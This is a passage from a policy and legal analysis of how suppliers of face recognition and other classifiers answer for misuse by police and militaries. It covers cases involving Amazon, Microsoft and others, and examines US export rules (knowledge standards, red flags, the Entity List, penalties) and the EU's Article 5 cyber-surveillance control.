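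The moratorium continued past its first year. In May 2026, the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still barred police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The terms separately set conditions for "law enforcement agencies", which covers any government body whose main work is criminal investigation, arrest and prosecution. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before the agency acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. Agencies must also tell the public how they use face recognition. Except in an emergency, they need an independent review, such as a court order, to keep a particular person under sustained surveillance.

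The difference between "police departments" and "law enforcement agencies" leaves room to argue about whom Amazon's moratorium covers. When Computer Weekly asked whether it covered the FBI, Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium and said that nothing in a Justice Department disclosure showed the FBI breaking it. Amazon also said that Rekognition has many functions that don't analyse faces. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition, docs differ* reports that a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement despite the moratorium, which Amazon denies. In October 2025 Biometric Update reported that an AWS team was promoting other companies' surveillance tools to American police, including Veritone's face tracking, so a supplier can restrict its own classifier while helping to sell another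 company's.

The moratorium does not mention armed forces. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers in early 2024 for use with Rekognition. The department had told Amazon it intended to use the service for face recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. An AWS spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and the military declined to comment on its contracts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

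Both accounts could be true, since a company can learn of a customer's plan without watching the customer carry it out. If someone at Amazon read the notice, Amazon had actual knowledge that the military planned to use Rekognition on faces, but it did not necessarily know of any unlawful use. The military reportedly used the service to identify hostages as well as suspected militants. But in March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli face recognition in Gaza had mistaken civilians for militants and led to wrongful detentions. A diligent supplier that had received such a notice would have asked questions by then.

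Amazon's lack of visibility is also partly a choice. Unless customers opt out, its public terms allow it to store the content they submit to Rekognition and use it to improve the service. The terms of its Israeli government contract may differ.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence unit in the Guardian's report on stored phone calls, are the best-documented case of a supplier learning about misuse after the sale, although they mainly concern cloud storage. The company sold Israel's defence ministry storage and AI services, including translation, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance. In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products, and Microsoft employees protested, according to The New Arab. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents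 and hired an outside firm in a review that cleared the ministry in May.

The Guardian's article of 6 August was more specific. Smith told employees that the evidence Microsoft then found concerned the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The cut-off came seven weeks after the article.

Microsoft may have had reason to know earlier, since some of the relevant records may well have been in its files in May. But a defence ministry can have many reasons to store a lot of data, and the volume alone doesn't show that the data includes intercepted phone calls. The charge of insufficient diligence is stronger, because the press and Microsoft's own staff had already raised the alarm and the first review missed what the second found. Still, Microsoft did investigate both times. It would have been much closer to willful blindness if it had read the August article and declined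 to investigate.

The cut-off may have done little to stop the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The digital-rights group EFF wrote to Amazon and Google about their human rights commitments but received no substantive reply. A supplier that withdraws ends its own contribution, but the next supplier then has much better documentation for assessing the customer.

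### Who answers for a wrong match

TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* (2026) describes British shoppers whom stores wrongly accused of theft because of face recognition. Staff at one shop told a woman to leave, saying she had stolen meat the week before, although she and her husband had not been there for months. According to the article, it was very unclear who was to blame. Such an accusation depends on the supplier's model, the threshold, the watchlist photograph and the employee who acts on the match, so the supplier can blame the watchlist or the employee, and the shop can blame the software. AWS's terms assign part of the responsibility in advance by requiring police customers to have a trained person check each match. In the British police case, Cognitec could point to upgrades that the police had not installed.

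Customers can also add components to a system after they buy it. The American company Flock sells cameras that read number plates. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) reports that another company, Vidizmo, is offering to run face recognition on data exported from those cameras. Flock's customers could turn a number-plate system into a face recognition system by buying a component from another company.

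Some American lawmakers have responded by restricting users. In May 2026, Erie County in New York State banned businesses from using face recognition after a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*). A bill in Congress would require explicit congressional authorisation for federal biometric systems (Kimery 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Such rules make some deployments unlawful but do not specify what the suppliers of the parts should have checked.

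The buyer's country alone is a poor guide to the risk. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) gives examples of the authoritarian use of face recognition from Brazil and the United Kingdom, as well as from Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026), which draws on a survey of immigration lawyers and advocates, lists face recognition among the technologies that governments use to monitor migrants. It also describes how German authorities analysed asylum seekers' phones, relying on the French company Atos, which integrated tools from Sweden's MSAB and Austria's T3K-Forensics. An asylum seeker with a complaint would have had to consider three companies in three countries, as well as the German authorities.

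### Research on people and tools for everyone

Surveillance uses often begin with ordinary research. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to the publisher's summary in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. 404 Media, which interviewed Kalluri about an earlier version of the paper, reported that the team had read and labelled 100 papers and 100 patents by hand. With samples of that size, the percentages could be off by six or seven points either way.

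The study also found that papers often referred to people as "objects", which can hide what a method can be used for. A supplier that builds on such a method can't rely on the paper to mention surveillance. But the figures are little evidence of how often anyone has abused the technology. A patented invention may never become a product, a citation doesn't prove that the invention depended on the paper, and software that extracts data about people may do so to help a car avoid pedestrians. Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says only that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies.

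Finished tools are just as hard to classify. According to an article published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Unit 8200 used tools such as Google Photos to identify Palestinians at checkpoints. Millions of people use the same product to sort family pictures. Biometric Update reported that in October 2023 a civilian-led project used Amazon's Rekognition to find people missing or dead after the Hamas attack, then handed the work to the Israeli military because the data was sensitive. An Amazon employee reviewing that account would have seen both a humanitarian project and a military customer.

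### How much each sign is worth

The strongest sign in these cases is a feature with few benign uses, which the supplier can recognise before it has a buyer. Customisation for one user is almost as strong, because someone has to describe the task to the supplier's engineers. Such customisation is central to the accusation that Cisco adapted its network equipment for the Chinese police. Marketing that names the use, like Axis's story about Guilin, is good evidence of what a company knew, but the absence of such marketing proves little. *Imagining machine vision*, a study of the Chinese AI industry, describes a CloudWalk promotional video that follows a couple through their morning and lists finance and education among the company's fields, but also mentions crowd counting and tracking individuals from one camera to another.

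Hindsight makes all of these signs look clearer than they were. Amnesty chose sales to Chinese government bodies because they pointed to high risks, and nobody lists the police sales that led to no abuse. Suppose that a face-matching model has 1,000 buyers and that 20 of them will misuse it. Police forces make up 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. Anyone who later studies the scandals will find police forces in 80% of them. But when a police force places an order, the chance that it will misuse the model is only 16 in 114, or 14%.

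A buyer's record changes the estimate. If 12 of the 16 abusive forces have a documented history of ethnic profiling, and so do 12 of the 98 others, the chance of misuse by a force with such a history is 12 in 24, or 50%. If eight of the 20 abusers and one of the 980 other buyers ask for a detector of one minority, the chance of misuse by a buyer who makes that request is eight in nine, or 89%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same supplier could reasonably sell to one police force, question a second and refuse a third. A 14% chance is far below the high probability that willful blindness requires, though ignoring it may already be reckless. A supplier that sold despite an 89% chance could hardly claim that it did not know.

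## Checking a sale against United States export rules

A supplier that has estimated the chance of misuse still has to find out whether the law forbids the sale. In the United States, that depends mainly on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. An exporter checks, in order, whether the regulations apply to the item, whether a control list covers it, whether the buyer is on a list of restricted parties, and whether a catch-all control applies. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items because of their intended use or user, and they usually depend on what the exporter knows. The other checks mostly don't depend on knowledge, so a company that ships a listed item or supplies a listed buyer without the required licence can owe a civil penalty even for an honest mistake.

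### What the regulations leave out

The regulations apply to items in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and some foreign-made items that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A European supplier may therefore need an American licence. In June 2026 the Bureau fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and car software from two German subsidiaries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The items needed licences because the subsidiaries' plants used equipment derived from American technology and the end users included Huawei, a restricted Chinese company, or its affiliates.

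Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes most software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on an open website, though some encryption software is still covered. A developer who posts a face-embedding model for anyone to copy and repost therefore needs no licence, whoever downloads it. A company that licenses the same model privately to one integrator can't use the exclusion.

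It is harder to tell whether the exclusion covers downloadable weights that come with terms of use. It would not apply if the terms ban passing copies to others. Terms that forbid surveillance but let anyone redistribute the model restrict use, not dissemination, so the exclusion probably still applies, though the Bureau could argue otherwise if every new recipient must accept the same terms. Open publication therefore gives the supplier the least control over its component and the fewest obligations under these rules, which is awkward for anyone who wants export law to prevent misuse.

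Hosted services can also fall outside the rules, because the Bureau has taken the view in advisory opinions that a supplier does not export software when the customer only uses it on the supplier's servers. A company may therefore not be making an export when it lets a foreign police force upload photographs to its servers for face matching, although it would be if it sent the force a face-matching kit.

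### Two attempts to control classifiers by list

The Commerce Control List describes controlled items and gives each entry a code. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Any other item the regulations cover is classified as EAR99, and normally needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country or a restricted buyer, or is meant for a prohibited use.

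In January 2020 the Bureau added an entry for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. According to the original rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The entry covered only software with all of four features:

- a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples;
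- a step that makes the positive examples more uniform in scale, colour and rotation;
- training of a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used for images, on those examples;
- detection of the objects by matching their rotational pattern.

A supplier could check whether its product met this definition without knowing anything about the buyer. But a product could easily fall outside the definition. A code library with no graphical interface did not meet it, and neither did a finished vehicle detector that its user could not retrain.

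The classification was set to last a year, and the Bureau could extend it twice while the United States sought agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The pandemic prevented the group from formally meeting in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The second extension ran to January 6, 2023. Any further extension required a determination by a senior official and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In June 2026 the official table, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still listed the 2023 date and no later amendment. The control has therefore lapsed, and the software is EAR99 unless another entry covers it. The software's description is still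 in the table, so a supplier that reads only the description could easily think the control is in force.

The list covers fingerprint systems and polygraphs but has never had a separate entry for face recognition. In July 2024 the Bureau proposed adding one. The preamble in the Federal Register (2024) describes the target as systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. The proposed entries were broader, covering "facial recognition systems" and software specially designed to analyse and match facial features for face recognition, with exceptions for software used solely to detect people or to let individuals unlock devices and enter buildings.

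A general face-embedding model would probably have needed a licence for most countries under this wording, because the same network can serve a phone lock or a crowd search and so is not "solely" for unlocking. Other products were harder to classify, and National Law Review gave the example of airport systems that scan travellers' faces. The wording might also have missed some of the most troubling classifiers. The preamble warns that face recognition can be used to infer ethnicity or religion, but a stand-alone ethnicity classifier assigns a face to a group without matching it to anyone, and an emotion classifier doesn't match faces either.

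The Bureau had asked for views on such controls in 2020. Of 22 comments, 11 favoured controls based on the use and user over those based on a list. Exporters argued that the items are widely available and have many harmless uses, such as keyless entry to cars, and that a list soon goes out of date. Other commenters described governments that use face recognition to track people and link their movements to biometric profiles. Civil society groups supported the 2024 proposals in a joint comment published by Human Rights Watch (2024) and recommended a further control on "remote biometric identification". The Bureau expected fewer than 200 additional licence applications from the whole proposal.

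The Bureau has not adopted the face recognition controls and seems to have dropped them. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the Commerce Department's 2025 agenda listed a proposal to add and remove crime-control items as withdrawn, and this may be the proposal that included face recognition. The firm's summary of the mid-2026 agenda showed no face recognition rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. A face-embedding model is therefore normally EAR99, unless another feature, such as encryption, brings it under a different entry.

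The list also briefly covered the weights of some AI models. A January 2025 rule controlled closed weights, meaning those the developer has not published, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It targeted models trained with far more computing power than a typical classifier. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and removed the entry on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

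### Restricted buyers and catch-all controls

A supplier of an EAR99 component next checks the Entity List for the buyer's name. By July 2024 the Bureau had added 103 organisations to the list on human rights grounds. Those added in October 2019 included police bureaus in Xinjiang and companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime. The licence requirement for these buyers covers even EAR99 items, so an American supplier needs a licence to sell SenseTime a general face model that it could sell freely to an unlisted competitor.

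A sale that involves no listed party may still need a licence under catch-all controls. These cover otherwise uncontrolled items when the exporter has knowledge of certain uses or users, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and, in some countries, military intelligence. The Bureau can also notify a company that a particular sale needs a licence. A control on military end users applies to some national police forces, but for China it covers only specified items, which do not include EAR99 software.

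None of these controls specifically targets repression, mass surveillance or ethnic profiling. The July 2024 proposal would have come closest, by requiring a licence whenever an exporter knew that an item on the Commerce Control List was meant for a "foreign-security end user" in a country that is under an American arms embargo, such as China, or that the United States treats as a sponsor of terrorism. The term included any body with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, down to city police, and private firms that do such work for governments. The proposal would not have covered EAR99 components, because they are not on the control list.

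The table shows how these checks apply to an American supplier of the face-embedding kit and an emotion classifier if both products are EAR99 today and the Bureau has sent the supplier no notice.

| Transaction | Licence needed today? | Under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Posting the kit online for anyone to copy and repost | No | No |
| Selling the kit to an unlisted city police force in China that plans ethnic profiling | No | Yes |
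| Selling the kit to SenseTime | Yes | Yes |
| Selling the kit to an unlisted integrator that will hand it to a listed police bureau in Xinjiang | Yes | Yes |
| Selling the emotion classifier to an unlisted city police force in China | No | Probably not |

The sale to the police force that plans ethnic profiling needs no licence even if the supplier knows about the plan, because American export law applies its broad definition of knowledge to only a narrow set of facts. The Bureau considers human rights when it reviews licence applications, and in 2020 it extended that policy to items controlled for other reasons, but it reviews a sale only if the supplier has to apply.

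Americans also need a licence to support foreign weapons programmes or certain military intelligence services, even if they supply no item that the regulations cover. An American developer whose published face model needs no licence might therefore still need a licence to help one of those services install it.

### What counts as knowledge

If the integrator might sell the kit to a military intelligence service for which a catch-all control requires a licence, whether the supplier has broken the rules depends on the definition of "knowledge" in section 772.1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) quotes this definition.

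The definition covers "positive knowledge that a circumstance exists", which the supplier has if its manager has read a signed contract between the integrator and the service. It also covers positive knowledge that a circumstance is "substantially certain to occur", for example when the integrator has won the service's tender and only the delivery date is undecided.

Knowledge also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur. A manager who puts the chance of the sale at 80% would have this knowledge, even if the integrator has not yet agreed to it. The regulations give no percentage. Export lawyer Michael Huneke said that the standard "isn't scientific" and that companies should be ready to defend the checks they made, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say*.

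Under the rest of the definition, the Bureau may infer awareness from "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person", such as when a manager reads that the service is the customer and approves the order anyway. The facts must be known, so a newspaper article that nobody at the supplier read would not count. The Bureau may also infer awareness from "willful avoidance of facts", such as leaving an email unopened because its subject line mentions the service. The general law of willful blindness requires avoidance, but under this definition avoidance is only one kind of evidence, and a supplier that was aware of a high probability has knowledge even if it avoided nothing.

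The regulations treat "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge", which makes the definition of knowledge less clear. The complacent manager who honestly saw only a 5% chance has no knowledge under the definition's main text, but the supplier would be liable under the usual meaning of "reason to know". The Bureau tried to settle this in 2004.

### Red flags and the duty to ask

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains how to act under this definition in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, known as the "Know Your Customer" guidance. The Bureau states that the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations, but exporters rely on it because it describes when they may trust what a customer tells them.

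The exporter first looks for red flags. The standard examples come from trade in goods, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers or a buyer who declines the installation that normally comes with a machine. If no red flag appears in the information it receives, the exporter has no duty to inquire or to "go behind" the customer's statements, unless a specific rule requires it. A supplier can therefore accept an integrator's statement that the kit is for phone locks if nothing contradicts it.

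Once a red flag appears, the supplier must inquire into the use, the user and the destination. A question from the integrator about matching faces in drone footage, for example, would not fit a sale for phone locks. The supplier then reviews everything it has learned and may go ahead if it finds an innocent explanation. Otherwise, it should abandon the sale or submit the facts to the Bureau, usually in a licence application. A supplier that goes ahead without an explanation risks a finding that it had knowledge. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* makes the same point about the Bureau's guidance on AI chips, under which ignoring a red flag could be enough for an enforcement action.

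The guidance also forbids self-blinding, which means cutting off information that would normally reach the firm, for example by instructing sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the actual end use. Such a policy does not protect the firm from liability, and the Bureau would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. Firms also need procedures for passing warnings to senior staff, because the Bureau can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company and may regard a lack of procedures as self-blinding. The supplier in the earlier example, whose salesperson, engineer and policy analyst each knew part of the story, would be in a weak position without such procedures.

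For suppliers of classifiers, the main weakness of this system is that the duty to ask depends on information that "comes to your firm". A supplier need not search the news for reports about its customer, so a company that learns less about its customers has fewer duties. The official list of red flags is also of limited help. Many of its 29 entries are about chips or freight, and none mentions surveillance, police or human rights. A few do apply to classifiers. One is a buyer who is evasive about whether the product is for domestic use or re-export. Another is an order from a new customer for an item that the supplier designed or modified for a company now on the Entity List. For example, if a supplier once built a custom face detector for a company that the Bureau later listed, and an unknown firm then asks for the same detector, the supplier must find out why before it sells.

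### The 2004 proposal

In October 2004 the Bureau proposed to make the standard more objective. An exporter would have had knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was "more likely than not". This phrase replaced "high probability". The proposal also removed the requirement that disregarded facts be "known to the person", and clarified that the Bureau could infer awareness from evidence other than conscious disregard and willful avoidance.

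The Bureau said that changing "high probability" to "more likely than not" would not alter its policy, because in its experience companies already treated the two alike. That may have been true of cautious exporters, but the two standards differ in law. A supplier that puts the chance of a prohibited sale at 55% has an arguable defence under "high probability" and none under "more likely than not". A complacent manager who put the chance at 5% would also have lost under the change, because a reasonable person's estimate would have counted instead of the manager's own.

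The proposal would have raised the number of listed red flags from 12 to 23. New ones included a customer that spells its name differently on different shipments and a product calibrated for an altitude that doesn't match its stated destination. What counted as a red flag would have depended on the exporter's role, so a manufacturer would have had to notice unusual technical specifications that a freight company might miss. Under the proposal, exporters would inquire by asking the customer, searching publications and the internet, and consulting official sources. A firm that builds equipment to order would have had to inquire further than a distributor of ordinary goods. By that measure, a supplier that trains a custom classifier for one client would have had to ask more questions than a supplier of a standard kit.

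In return, the Bureau offered exporters a safe harbour from knowledge attributed to them under the reasonable-person test. To qualify, a company had to obtain any licence that the item or destination required, check the parties against the government's lists, resolve all red flags and report to the Bureau how it had done so. The Bureau expected to answer most reports within 45 days, and the company could not apply for a licence for the same transaction while it waited. The safe harbour did not cover a company that actually knew the fact, or was aware that it was more likely than not to be true, even if the Bureau had approved its report.

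The Bureau of Industry and Security received 18 comments, nine of them from associations, and withdrew the whole proposal on October 18, 2006. According to its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006), the most common objection was that the new definition changed the substance of the law, and commenters saw no reason for any change. Some wanted the Bureau to revise or delete 12 of the red flags. Others called the safe harbour too complex and predicted that few firms would use it, since applying for a licence might be simpler and faster. The Bureau concluded that the proposal would neither clarify exporters' responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective.

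The old definition therefore remains in force. A company accused of having "reason to know" can argue that this definition contains no reasonable-person test, because the Bureau thought it necessary to try to add one by amendment. The Bureau can reply that it described most of the amendment as a clarification.

### Presumptions and ownership

More recently the Bureau has found other ways to make a particular exporter's beliefs matter less, such as announcing that a licence was probably required. In May 2025 it published guidance on certain advanced chips made in China, including Huawei's Ascend chips. The Bureau reasoned that their production had probably involved American technology, so there was "a high probability" that someone had needed a licence to design or make them. The regulations forbid anyone to use or deal in an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection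 with it. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025), data centres that want to comply would have to stop using these chips unless the supplier confirms that it had the Bureau's authorisation or someone obtains it.

The guidance did not amend the definition of knowledge, but a company that has read it can hardly say it thought a violation unlikely. A company that never saw the guidance could still argue that it lacked awareness, although that would be a weak argument for a large data centre with a compliance department.

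In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated* (2025) warned that exporters may need a licence to supply advanced chips for training AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, if they know that the model will serve weapons or military intelligence purposes. It added that the Bureau may put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they broke no rule. Further guidance listed 11 new red flags for chip sales and seven checks that companies should make on new customers. One check is whether a data centre has enough power for the chips it orders, which an exporter would have to investigate even if nothing looked suspicious.

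Under a rule of January 2025, manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are of a controlled type meant for data centres if the chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list. A manufacturer can rebut this presumption only in permitted ways, which the rule of November 2026 narrowed. A manufacturer that is unsure must therefore treat the chip as controlled, whereas the ordinary red-flag procedure lets an exporter go ahead if there are no warning signs.

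The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would affect ordinary sales the most. The Bureau had long applied a listing only to the named organisation, so a subsidiary could often buy what its listed parent could not. The new rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together hold 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If SenseTime owned 30% of an integrator and Hikvision owned 25%, the rule would cover the integrator because their combined share is 55%. The supplier would need a licence even if it had never heard of the owners.

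Under a new red flag that accompanies the rule, an exporter that knows of a listed owner would have "an affirmative duty" to determine the percentage of ownership. If it could not, it would need a licence where the restrictions on that owner require one, unless an exception applied. This would be a large change for a component supplier, because the shareholders of a small private integrator can be very hard to trace.

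The rule applied for about six weeks before the Bureau suspended it for a year in November 2025, during trade negotiations with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then a supplier may sell EAR99 components to an unlisted subsidiary, though a connection with a listed parent still warrants questions. For example, if a new customer's senior managers also work for a listed company, existing guidance requires further checks.

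### Penalties

In August 2024 the Bureau reached a $5.8 million settlement with TE Connectivity, an American maker of connectors and sensors, over sales of simple parts to Chinese organisations linked to hypersonic weapons, drones and military electronics. In December 2024 a US Senate report criticised the Bureau for never imposing significant penalties on companies that knew of a high probability of a violation. The next notable settlement, with Alpha and Omega Semiconductor in mid-2025, was for only $4.25 million. In its order, the Bureau said the company knew or had reason to know of the violations, but Huneke said the case did not rest on the high-probability standard.

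Much larger penalties followed.

| Company | Date | Amount | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | $140 million, including criminal penalties and forfeiture | Sold chip-design tools to an alias of a listed Chinese military university |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | About $252 million | Used the wrong legal test for equipment it assembled in South Korea |
| Bosch | June 2026 | About $36 million | Missed a rule that covered its German-made products |

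Cadence's case is the most relevant to component suppliers, because it sold software and other design tools to a customer that concealed its identity. After its legal team had identified red flags and worked to end the relationship, Cadence still supplied an associated organisation. It admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. The Bureau's documents, as quoted by Miller & Chevalier, alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was and was aware of circumstances that "should have prompted further diligence". The second phrase closely resembles the reasonable-person test that the Bureau withdrew in 2006, but Cadence settled, so no court decided whether the definition of knowledge extends that far.

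The Applied Materials penalty was the second highest in the Bureau's history and the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. The Bureau imposed it for a mistake about the law, not for failing to investigate a customer. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were end users, but its small American export team lacked the expertise to apply a new rule. Neither case answers the Senate's criticism, because neither depended on a company's awareness of a high probability.

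The Bureau may bring such cases soon. One of its officials told companies in 2025 that it would seek larger penalties where there were red flags or inadequate checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025). The Bureau's enforcement budget rose by $44 million for 2026, and it has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement staff. But its recent cases have focused on chips and high-performance computing, and a supplier of face or emotion classifiers that sells only to unlisted buyers will often have broken no rule the Bureau enforces.

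## Checking a sale against European Union export rules

Unlike American export law, European Union law has a catch-all control aimed at repression. It is in Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's main law on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, which took effect in September 2021. The article covers "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on the EU's control list but are meant for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. It applies only to products that count as cyber-surveillance items, and a general face-embedding kit probably doesn't, no matter what its supplier knows about the buyer.

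Article 5 applies only to exports from the EU. If a German supplier licenses its kit to a Spanish integrator, the supplier isn't exporting anything. The integrator becomes an exporter when it sells the finished system to a police force outside the EU.

### Two triggers

Under Article 5(1), an exporter needs a licence if a national export authority informs it that its items "are or may be intended" for one of the prohibited uses. Under Article 5(2), an exporter that is "aware", according to its own due diligence findings, that the items "are intended" for such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. BAFA, the German export authority, says in its non-binding leaflet for exporters, *Merkblatt zum Art. 5 der neuen EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung* (2021), that the wording differs on purpose. An exporter therefore does not have to notify the authority of a misuse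 that is only possible, although the authority can require a licence because of it.

Exporters need a licence for items on the EU's control list, whatever they know about how the buyer will use them. The list covers several kinds of surveillance technology, such as phone interception systems and tools for operating spyware, but not general face recognition or emotion classifiers.

The misuse must also be serious. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the European Commission issued as a non-binding recommendation, normally treat systematic or widespread violations as serious. An isolated violation can qualify if its effect on the victims is severe. Police profiling of a whole minority would very likely meet this test. An employer's unfair rejection of job applicants because of an emotion classifier probably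 would not, so Article 5 offers little protection against ordinary discrimination by private firms.

### When a classifier is a cyber-surveillance item

Under the regulation, a cyber-surveillance item is a product "specially designed" for the "covert surveillance" of people through data in computer or telecommunications systems, which the product may monitor, extract, collect or analyse.

A product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. General-purpose components do not meet this test. The face-embedding kit was built to compare faces for phone locks, border gates and photo searches, so covert surveillance was at most one of several purposes. Emotion classifiers for laboratory research or for measuring customer satisfaction do not meet the test either.

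Surveillance is "covert" when people cannot objectively expect it. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued in 2024 that much face recognition would struggle to meet this definition, because many of the most worrying systems use footage from cameras that everyone can see. BAFA reads the definition more broadly and gives face recognition software as an example of a product that may meet it, because someone can collect footage openly and then analyse it without people's knowledge. The Council's guidelines also recognise that data from public places can be processed covertly. The broader reading seems better, since a shopper who notices a camera doesn't necessarily expect the police to search a month of footage for her face. But the supplier can still argue that it did not design its software mainly for such searches.

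The data must also come from an information or telecommunications system. Cameras that film people in public don't meet the definition on their own because they don't take data from such a system. Software that analyses stored video can meet it, and a complete system of cameras and AI may also qualify. The Council of the European Union lists face and emotion recognition among the technologies that may need particular vigilance, but tells exporters to examine carefully whether the software was specially designed for covert surveillance.

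The guidelines contain no worked cases, although businesses asked for them. The answers in this table are therefore inferences from the definition.

| Product exported to a police force | Cyber-surveillance item? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General face-embedding kit | No | Its developers had many uses in mind |
| Emotion classifier for studies with consenting subjects | No | The surveillance is neither covert nor the main purpose |
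| Emotion classifier built to score people in stored street footage | Probably | The people filmed don't expect the analysis |
| Face search built to trace people through stored footage | Arguable | The supplier may say that its main purpose was to solve known crimes |
| Detector for one ethnic minority in stored street footage | Probably | It has few other uses, and the people filmed don't expect to be sorted |
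| Voice-matching model built for intercepted calls | Probably | Interception is covert, and the model analyses telecommunications data |

Suppliers of voice models have a further reason for caution. BAFA advises exporters to check the equipment lists in EU sanctions against countries such as Iran and Belarus, even for sales elsewhere, because the listed items may also be cyber-surveillance items. Those lists include speaker-recognition and pattern-recognition equipment.

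Under the guidelines, exporters should also assess whether a product could be "part or component of a system" that leads to abuse. Bromley and Maletta think that the control could cover components, such as tools that inspect the contents of internet traffic and have ordinary security uses, but only if they were themselves specially designed for covert surveillance. The order of the checks supports this reading, because the exporter first decides whether its product is a cyber-surveillance item and only then considers how someone might misuse it. A supplier of a general-purpose face-embedding kit therefore has no duty to notify anyone under Article 5(2), even if it knows that an integrator will put the kit into a system for tracking dissidents. But if the supplier retrains the kit on street footage for that integrator, covert surveillance may be the new version's main purpose.

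Sweden's export authority has applied the phrase "specially designed" narrowly. The Swedish company MSAB sells tools that can bypass a phone's passcode and copy its messages, photos and location history. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that the authority told researchers such tools may fall outside the controls because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. On that reading, a general face model is unlikely to be covered.

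A supplier cannot decide alone whether a borderline product meets the definition. For unlisted items, member states and the Commission decide this case by case in a joint expert group, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

### What an exporter must know

If the product qualifies, the next question is whether the supplier is "aware" of the intended misuse. The Council of the European Union explains that awareness implies "positive knowledge of the intended misuse" and that neither the mere possibility of misuse nor a theoretical risk with no basis in the facts of the sale is enough. But the exporter may not stay passive, because awareness "requires that the exporter has taken steps" to learn enough to assess the risks.

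Read literally, Article 5(2) does not require a supplier that makes no checks to notify anyone, because the supplier has no due diligence findings and so is aware of nothing. The guidelines treat inquiry as part of awareness to prevent this result, but failing to ask about a fact doesn't make a supplier aware of it. They also leave the strength of the duty unclear, because they describe due diligence as required but say that exporters are "encouraged" to carry out the specific reviews. Human Rights Watch concludes that the regulation does not compel exporters to search for risks.

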